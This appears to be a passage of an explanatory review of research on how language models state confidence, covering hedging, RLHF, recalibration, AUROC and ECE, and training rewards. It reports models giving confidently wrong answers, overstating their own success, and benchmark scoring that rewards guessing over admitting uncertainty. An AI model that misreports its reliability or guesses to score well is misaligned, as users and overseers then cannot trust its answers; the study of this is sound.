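A model's level of confidence seems to be partly a matter of style. Researchers have found that changing the style changes the confidence while the answers stay the same, and that the level of confidence indicates little about how often the model is right. Models do hedge somewhat more when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked about uncertainty. But hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56.

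### How training discourages hedging

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a chatbot through instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of good answers, and often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, raters choose the better of two answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters dislike hedges, the chatbot learns to avoid them.

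Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against hedging in the models and data of 2023. They had an open reward model score differently worded replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82, and hedged ones ("I think it's") −1.86.

The human preferences behind these scores were much weaker. In the data that trained the reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Raters may have rejected some of the hedged texts because they were worse answers, since this comparison doesn't hold the content fixed. Still, the chatbots changed in the direction one would expect. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the versions with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges.

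Grading may push models in the same direction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores better however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, a guess earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

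Kalai and colleagues imagine a model A that signals its uncertainty and never makes things up, and a model B that is similar but always guesses when unsure. B scores higher on most current benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Kalai and colleagues want the people who run such benchmarks to change the scoring, because a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh the benchmarks that reward guessing.

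This argument explains a shortage of "I don't know" better than a shortage of "probably", because a grader who looks only for the right year gives "It was probably 1648" the same mark as "It was 1648". The argument identifies an incentive but does not measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from it.

Both pressures can damage the ranking as well as raise the level. If model B states its guesses as flatly as the things it knows, readers can no longer tell from its text which statements are guesses.

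### The same answer, presented as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested style more directly by holding the answer fixed. They showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question and one of its options, and asked how likely that option was to be right. They placed the option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message.

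The models were more confident in the option when it seemed to be their own. The average difference was 15.8 points for the probability of the word "true", 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for labels running from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B.

Because the question and the option were identical, this difference can't come from what the model knows. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call it an ownership bias. The term is slightly loose, since they put all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, including ones the model would not have chosen. They suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating, which lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they measured confidence. They measured only ECE, the Brier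 score and average confidence, so it remains open whether this also changes the ranking.

Instruction tuning contributes more to overconfidence than the chat format does. In a separate test using the probabilities of the answer options, instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average. Adding the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, raised it by a further 0.027.

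### Comparing models by their tone

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 655 questions from medical licensing exams, each in three wordings. The models had to divide 100% of confidence among four options. All 12 are now well behind the best models, so the figures matter mainly as an example of how far tone and accuracy can come apart. These are five of them, from the most confident to the least:

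| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 56.5% |

Across models, mean confidence fell as accuracy rose (r = −0.40). Omar and colleagues report a P value of 0.001 for this correlation, but they seem to have calculated it over 60 combinations of model and specialty, so each model counts five times. The 12 overall results give a similar correlation of −0.43, but a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in six if confidence and accuracy were unrelated. The study is therefore weak evidence that better models are generally less confident, though it is good evidence that a confident tone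 doesn't indicate a better model.

A hospital that chose the more confident-sounding model would have picked Gemini over GPT-4o and received more wrong answers. Choosing the less confident model isn't safe either, since Qwen2-72B sounded less sure than GPT-4 and was also less accurate. The hospital also couldn't rely on pooling answers from Gemini and GPT-4o and checking the least confident ones, because Gemini was more confident on average when it was wrong than GPT-4o was when it was right.

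Confidence did little to distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Averaged over all 12 models, it was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The scores were also too spread out for such a small gap to separate the two well. GPT-4o's scores, for example, had a standard deviation of about 15 points, nearly three times the gap between its right and wrong answers.

### Two methods of recalibration

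Anyone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can correct a model's level of confidence afterwards. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used the two standard methods, temperature scaling for token probabilities and isotonic regression for stated confidence.

*Temperature scaling* starts from the logits, the raw scores that a model computes for the possible next tokens. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

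$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of option i, and τ, the scaling temperature, is normally 1. The procedure has three steps.

1. Collect the logits for a set of questions with known answers.
2. Try different values of τ and keep the one that gives the lowest calibration error.
3. Use that τ for all new questions.

If four options have logits of 4, 2, 0 and 0, the first has a probability of 85% at τ = 1. At τ = 4, close to the value Kumaran and colleagues found for GPT-4o, its probability is 43%. It is still the most probable option, so the model's answer doesn't change.

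Kumaran and colleagues write that temperature scaling also leaves AUROC unchanged. This is guaranteed with two options but not with four. Suppose one question has logits of 10, 9, 0 and 0, and another has 2.2, 0, 0 and 0. At τ = 1 the top options get 73% and 75%, so confidence is slightly higher on the second question. At τ = 4 they get 51% and 37%, which reverses the order and so can change AUROC. A high temperature lowers confidence more when the remaining probability is spread over several weak options than when most of it is on one close rival. The effect on AUROC is probably small in most cases.

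*Isotonic regression* needs no logits, so it also works for percentages and verbal labels. It replaces each confidence value with the accuracy observed at that value, adjusting where necessary so that a higher value never maps to a lower accuracy. Suppose a model has given 100 graded answers at each of four confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
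| 65% | 40% | 40% |
| 75% | 55% | 52.5% |
| 85% | 50% | 52.5% |
| 95% | 70% | 70% |

The accuracies at 75% and 85% are in the wrong order, so the method pools those 200 answers and assigns their joint accuracy to each. If this created a new violation, the method would pool again. On these answers, ECE drops from 0.26 to zero, while AUROC rises from 0.607 to 0.613 because pooling turns some wrongly ordered pairs into ties. If stated confidence were unrelated to correctness, isotonic regression would turn it into something like the flat scores in the ten-answer example, all close to the model's overall accuracy.

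### What recalibration did for four models

Kumaran and colleagues took SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, and gave each question four options. They fitted the corrections on 1,000 questions and tested the models on another 1,000. After each answer, they used a separate prompt to show the model its answer and ask it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

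| | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence: ECE before | 0.241 | 0.266 | 0.159 | 0.187 |
| Stated confidence: ECE after | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Stated confidence: AUROC | 0.533 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.604 |
| Token probability: ECE before | 0.388 | 0.257 | 0.242 | 0.290 |
| Token probability: ECE after | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.107 | 0.079 |
| Token probability: AUROC | 0.631 | 0.746 | 0.681 | 0.703 |

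Recalibration cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032, according to the text of the paper, though its table has an even lower 0.001 for GPT-4o. The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.53–0.60, not far above chance, against 0.63–0.75 for token probability. (For three of the models the paper elsewhere gives token probability an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.90, perhaps because those figures cover all four options and not only the chosen one.)

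After correction, stated confidence had the lower ECE and the lower AUROC in all four models. An engineer who chose between the two signals by ECE would therefore pick the one that is worse at finding errors. The ECE comparison isn't quite fair, because isotonic regression can adjust the scale at any point, while temperature scaling adjusts only one parameter. This doesn't affect the gap in AUROC, which relabelling the confidence scale wouldn't close.

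### Whether confidence drives abstention

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether models act on their confidence. They repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token-based confidence from the first round, when it couldn't abstain, predicted these choices about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia or the question's wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

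Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If it gave the same answers in both rounds, it would have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it declined. It abstained more often when it was less confident, but its confidence only moderately predicted whether it was right.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding this difference to the model's activations on other questions lowered abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from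 abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

In the experiment, the researchers found an internal direction that controls abstention. It is less clear whether that direction represents confidence in the answer, because they built it from the difference between confidence in the answer and confidence in abstaining. The analysis has a similar weakness, since its measure of shifting confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, which is very close to the behaviour the measure is supposed to explain.

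In the last test, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T between 0 and 100. All four abstained more as T rose. At a calibrated confidence of 80%, a model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. DeepSeek switched at about 76% and GPT-4o at about 46%. Gemma hardly abstained at all until the researchers reworded the prompt. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 80% sure" therefore produces a different level of caution in each model, and anyone who uses such an instruction has to test it first.

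Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probability. The researchers suggest that both signals partly reflect a richer internal state. In Gemma, activations just before the answer did predict both signals, but they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, so they did not give the model a much better ranking of its answers to act on than the two signals did.

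### Whether training changes the order

Recalibration adjusts scores that a model has already produced. Training can change how the model produces them, so it could in principle improve their order too. A common approach in reinforcement learning is to reward a stated confidence *c* with 2*c* − *c*² if the answer is right and −*c*² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, the expected reward is 2*qc* − *c*², which is highest when the model states *c* = *q*.

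Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama-3-8B with this reward. Mean confidence fell from 0.869 to 0.403 and ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy changed little, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.358, the trained model's accuracy, would have given a score of 0.230, so a change in the overall level of confidence could alone have produced about four fifths of that improvement.

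The remainder requires scores that differ between right and wrong answers. Guo and colleagues don't report an AUROC for these scores, but they do compare average confidence. Before training, average confidence was 9 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Afterwards, the gap was between 16 and 36 points on each of five collections of questions. But training against overconfidence made the model underconfident on the easiest questions, those in TriviaQA, where it got 68.4% right with an average confidence of only about 48%.

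*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns that ECE may drop during reinforcement learning simply because accuracy rises. In an unsuccessful training run from *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the mean stated confidence of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 steps. ECE was 0.121 when accuracy peaked at 80.9% and 0.222 when accuracy fell to 68.8%. Both values exactly equal the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. AUROC fluctuated between 0.66 and 0.75. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the results don't show that the method fails in general.

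Wang and colleagues explain why a model's stated confidence can stay stuck near one value. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards of the outputs it produces, so the push towards or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model states "95%" in 99 answers out of 100, training rarely shows how "40%" would have been rewarded. They therefore first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples with a wide range of confidence values. The target for each example was halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. If the model got a question right 80% of the time, a right answer had a target of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4.

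All the training used mathematics questions. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight non-mathematics benchmarks. RLCR is the reward described above, and C3RL is another reward that takes confidence into account.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
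| Fine-tuning on confidence targets | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.684 | 0.480 | 0.622 |

Training can clearly improve how a model ranks its answers by confidence. RLCR raised AUROC by about 0.10 in mathematics and by 0.04 on other subjects. The mathematics gain is hard to reconcile with the same paper's plot of the training run, where AUROC stays flat, unless the plot covers different questions. Fine-tuning alone nearly halved ECE on the other subjects, which would look like a success if only calibration were measured, but it lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

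*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found a similar mixture in an agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Four calibration rewards raised AUROC by 0.048 to 0.101 in the early steps of a task. Only 5.7% of steps succeeded, and mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, so much of the drop in ECE came from the agent learning that it usually fails. The rewards did little to improve predictions of which whole tasks would succeed.

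Developers may have to choose whether to train for the order or the level of a model's confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that methods which improve only ECE or only AUROC can make the other worse. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains only for the order. Its method had the highest AUROC in every setting tested, and a simple recalibration can correct the level afterwards. This approach seems sensible wherever marked answers are available, since the level is easier to correct than the order.

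### A failed experiment and its rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state the confidence implied by how often its repeated answers agreed. The plan, registered before the evaluation, was to ask the model 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, count the right answers, and fine-tune it to state a matching confidence, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten. Cacioli kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers.

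AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter caused both drops by removing 893 questions, most of which the model had answered wrong all ten times. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model learned to output 95%.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities. A control model trained on the same targets shuffled at random stayed at 0.501, so practice at stating confidence doesn't explain the gain.

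The trained model almost always gave a confidence of either 95% or 5%. Of the 498 answers it rated at 95%, 77.1% were right, compared with 22.3% of the 494 it rated at 5%. These figures imply an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18. The model had learned to separate answers that were more likely to be right from those that were less likely, but not how reliable each group was. Recalibration could correct the two confidence values, but it couldn't rank the answers within either group. The training also lowered accuracy on trivia by 7.5 points.

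On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark that was not in the training data, AUROC rose more modestly, from 0.535 to 0.616. Reported accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to believe for a model this size after training on 2,000 trivia questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured 58% for the same model and 74% for one nearly seven times as large. Cacioli used a different program to read each version's answers because their formats differed, and the change of format may account for much of the increase.

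## How well stated confidence ranks a model's answers

The confidence a model states when asked usually helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but how much it helps depends on the task and the model. In studies from 2026, the AUROC of stated confidence ranges from barely above 0.5 to about 0.92. Kumaran and colleagues found values of 0.53 to 0.60, near the bottom of that range.

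### Results from 2026

The newest figures come from *EarthRecord* (November 2026), in which models answered 226 questions about land-use changes, based on satellite images, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1.

| Model | AUROC | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Answers at 0.9 or above | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4.8% | 100% |
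| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 41.3% | 96.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about equally well for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but Opus's average confidence in its right answers is slightly lower than Sol's in its wrong answers. A reviewer who checked every answer with a stated confidence below 0.9 would check 98% of Opus's answers and only 11% of Gemini 3 Flash's, even though Gemini's highest-confidence answers are wrong more often and its confidence separates right from wrong answers least well of the six models.

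*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), from September, compares stated confidence with agreement between ten sampled answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. These are 95% intervals for AUROC:

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement between ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.841–0.862 | 0.737–0.763 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.803–0.824 | 0.753–0.816 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.798–0.821 | 0.701–0.767 |
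| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.774–0.796 | 0.798–0.820 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, ranking answers by a single stated confidence works better than ranking them by agreement across ten attempts, and it takes a fraction of the compute. These models may often give the same wrong answer every time, in which case agreement can't reveal the error.

Stated confidence does much worse when a model acts as a judge and predicts which of two answers people will prefer. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.65 on four collections of such judgments. People disagree about which answer is better, so even confidence that perfectly reflected the model's limits couldn't predict every mismatch between the model's choice and a person's.

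More capable models don't always rank their answers better by confidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for GPT-4.1-nano, 0.786 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.644 for GPT-5-nano on a medical test. With only 108 questions per model, chance may account for some of these gaps. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined, though its confidence still varied with the quality of the evidence. The same problem arose with GPT-6 Sol on one set of specialist exam questions in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026). To measure how a strong model ranks its errors, evaluators need questions hard enough for it to get some wrong.

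On hard questions, models give many wrong answers with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories as question-answering agents. Of 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 72% were rated 80 or above on a scale of 0 to 100, and only 9% were rated below 50. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100. In one condition, 123 of its answers were in that range, with an average confidence of 98.5, but 82.9% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence ratings.

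Brier scores give only a rough measure of how well confidence ranks answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score, 0.103, with accuracies of 76.0% and 82.7%. If each model had given every answer a confidence equal to its own accuracy, Opus would have scored 0.182 and Gemini 0.143. Opus improved on this baseline by twice as much as Gemini, so its confidence scores probably separated right from wrong answers better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than its baseline of 0.247. Its ECE of 0.344 indicates that most of this gap came from the level of its confidence, but gives little information about how well that confidence ranked its answers.

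### Chatbots and people on the same tasks

Cash and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same five tasks between November 2023 and March 2025. Participants predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what quick sketches showed, and answered two sets of trivia questions with two options each. The second set was about an unnamed university, such as whether its women's basketball team had better grades than the men's, so nobody could look up the answers. The researchers used the chatbot versions open to non-paying users, from ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard in the first study to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku in the last. The table gives AUROC over all answers in each group:

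| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, 2023–24 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Oscars, March 2024 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Sketches, May–June 2024 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Trivia, January–February 2025 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| University facts, March 2025 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

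How well confidence ranked answers depended more on the task than on who did it. Everyone's confidence was fairly informative for sketches and nearly useless for university facts. People got about 52% right on both sets of trivia, barely better than chance, and someone who is only guessing has little basis for telling good guesses from bad ones. But knowledge didn't guarantee a good ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 64% of the university questions right, yet its AUROC was 0.52.

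Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised about one sketch in 20 but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Its stated confidence still tended to be higher for correct guesses than for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74, close to the human figure. That estimate is based on only about 28 correct guesses, and its 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.85.

The chatbots had a smaller calibration error than people in 13 of 24 comparisons and a larger one in seven. Their AUROC was better in 10 of 28 comparisons and worse in four, with no clear difference in the other 14. Each chatbot appears twice per study in those 28 because AUROC was calculated once on all answers pooled and once as an average across individual participants or chatbot sessions. People do better by the second method. For the Oscars, their AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.68, probably in part because pooling mixes bold people with cautious ones.

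The chatbot figures rest on less evidence than the number of answers suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2,200 trivia answers by answering the same 22 questions 100 times each. The narrow interval around its AUROC, 0.63 to 0.68, is therefore little guide to how well its stated confidence would rank its answers to other questions.

### Reasoning before the rating

A model's stated confidence can become much more informative if the model reasons first. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked DeepSeek R1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, 270 questions and controlled how much it wrote before answering. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Once it had used its token budget, they cut off the reasoning and had it give an answer and a confidence percentage. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten immediate answers to each question.

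| Questions | Method | Tokens used | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Stated, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | Stated, 200-token budget | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated, 200-token budget | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

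Over all the questions, AUROC rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning. Average confidence in correct answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%. In mathematics, reasoning also doubled accuracy, so the AUROCs with and without it come from quite different sets of right and wrong answers. The fact questions allow a better comparison because accuracy barely changed, and AUROC still rose by 0.18 on them.

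The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, predict DeepSeek's final answer from the reasoning text alone. If the text wavered between Cambridge and London, for instance, the prediction would be uncertain. At about 3,400 tokens, this uncertainty identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.85 for DeepSeek's own percentages. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden measure of confidence to report and can assess its uncertainty only by writing out alternatives. The experiment shows that the text is enough to recover most of the signal, but not that the text was DeepSeek's only source of information about its confidence. An AUROC of 0.66 for facts without any reasoning suggests that it had another.

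Reasoning doesn't always help. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had models classify texts, for example by labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Turning on reasoning changed the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.691 to 0.707 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 0.661 to 0.659 for Qwen3-32B.

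### Few values and many ties

The main obstacle to ranking answers by stated confidence is that models use few numbers, most of them high. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) cite their 2023 finding that GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of all questions from 12 collections. If half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones share a value, at least a quarter of all right-wrong pairs are tied.

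Newer models do the same. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six of them to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers at that value | Share at the top three values | Distinct values used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.88 |
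| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.74 |

These AUROCs are surprisingly high for such coarse scores, and Gemini's is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated at 100 and on 78% of all answers, so it was right on about 76% of the rest. A rating of 100 therefore hardly distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Even if Gemini had ranked all its lower-rated answers perfectly, its AUROC would be only about 0.57. The figures are averages over three collections, but averaging could explain the gap only if the collections differed enormously.

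Ties also limit the choice of threshold. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge 872 film reviews, it used eight confidence values and gave 95% more than half the time. Withholding the least confident 23.6% of its labels left the others 97.9% accurate. To reach 98% accuracy, a user would have to raise the threshold to the next value and withhold 39.7%.

### Whether a different scale helps

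Dai and Wang also varied the confidence scale. A scale from 0 to 20 gave a higher M-ratio than the usual 0 to 100 for all six models and a seventh, smaller one. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered the ratio, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2. Models kept favouring multiples of five even on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell well outside the limits.

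The advantage of the 0 to 20 scale is less certain than its consistency across models suggests. Dai and Wang calculate both parts of the M-ratio from confidence and correctness, the practice that Cacioli criticises. They also convert every scale to run from 0 to 1 and count a rating as high if it exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. A rating of 95 exceeds that threshold on a scale from 0 to 100, but not on one from 60 to 100, where it converts to 0.875. On a scale from 0 to 10, only a 10 counts as high. Some of the differences between scales may therefore come from where the threshold falls on each scale.

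Merdjanovska and colleagues found that stated confidence ranked answers almost equally well on a 0 to 100 scale and a 0 to 9 scale. They measured ranking by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share withheld. Switching from 0 to 100 to the shorter scale raised this area from 0.713 to 0.716 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.771 to 0.773 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the scale is easy to try, but there is no strong evidence yet that it improves the ranking much.

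### How ties reorder the methods

Tied confidence scores can inflate the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence and gets 70% right. A threshold can accept all the answers or none, and by convention the accuracy of accepting none is 100%. An evaluator who joins these two points with a straight line gets an area of 0.85, as if accuracy rose steadily while the model withheld more answers, but no threshold produces the points in between. A stepwise curve stays at 70% until the next real threshold, so its area is 0.70, which is the right value when confidence doesn't rank the answers at all.

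Merdjanovska and colleagues found straight lines in the code of several earlier papers. They tested what difference this makes for five methods with Qwen3-32B, averaged over four labelling tasks:

| Method | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | AUROC | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between four answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
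| Stated confidence in the two best guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 2.3 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 6.8 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 1.0 |

Agreement between four answers ranks first when straight lines join the points on the curve, but last when they don't. Agreement can take only a few values, so many answers tie and long straight lines make up much of its curve. Token probability has almost no ties, so the area under its curve is the same either way. Published comparisons that used straight lines may therefore have recommended the wrong method, particularly where they favoured small numbers of samples.

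To break the ties, the researchers use information that a stated number throws away. When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the other digits it could have written. They replace each digit with its average under those probabilities:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10\,d\,P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

If the first digit is 9 with a probability of 70% and 8 with 30%, it contributes 87. If the second is 5 with 80% and 0 with 20%, it contributes 4. The confidence is then 91, and another answer that also reads "95" may come out at 93. (The formula treats the two digits as independent, which they aren't quite, because most providers return probabilities only for the text that the model actually wrote.)

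The method raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 per task to at least 630. The stepwise area rose by 2.3 points, from 0.713 to 0.736, at no extra cost. On the film reviews, a user could reach 98% accuracy by withholding 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. AUROC rose by only 0.9 points, to 0.670, so the method mostly offers finer thresholds and is only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also needs token probabilities, which many providers don't release.

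### Asking the model to compare two answers

Another way to avoid ties is to have the model compare its answers instead of giving each one a number. Shrivastava and colleagues show a model two questions with its own answers and ask which one it is more confident it answered correctly. They repeat this with many random pairs and turn the choices into a score for each question. They reason that comparing two answers is easier for the model than choosing between 85% and 90% for one.

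The choices are noisy and sometimes circular, so sorting alone won't do. One solution is the Elo rating from chess, which treats each question as a player and each choice as the result of a match. All questions start at 1000. When the model chooses question *w* over question *l*, the procedure first works out how likely that result was from their current scores:

$$P(w\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(S_l-S_w)/K}}$$

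It then adds K × (1 − P) points to the winner and takes the same number from the loser. K is 400 in the standard settings. (An equation in the main text of the paper has the two scores the wrong way round, which would make the stronger question the expected loser. The algorithm printed beside it is correct.)

Take three questions from the start, on the capital of Australia, the Peace of Westphalia and the death of Tycho Brahe.

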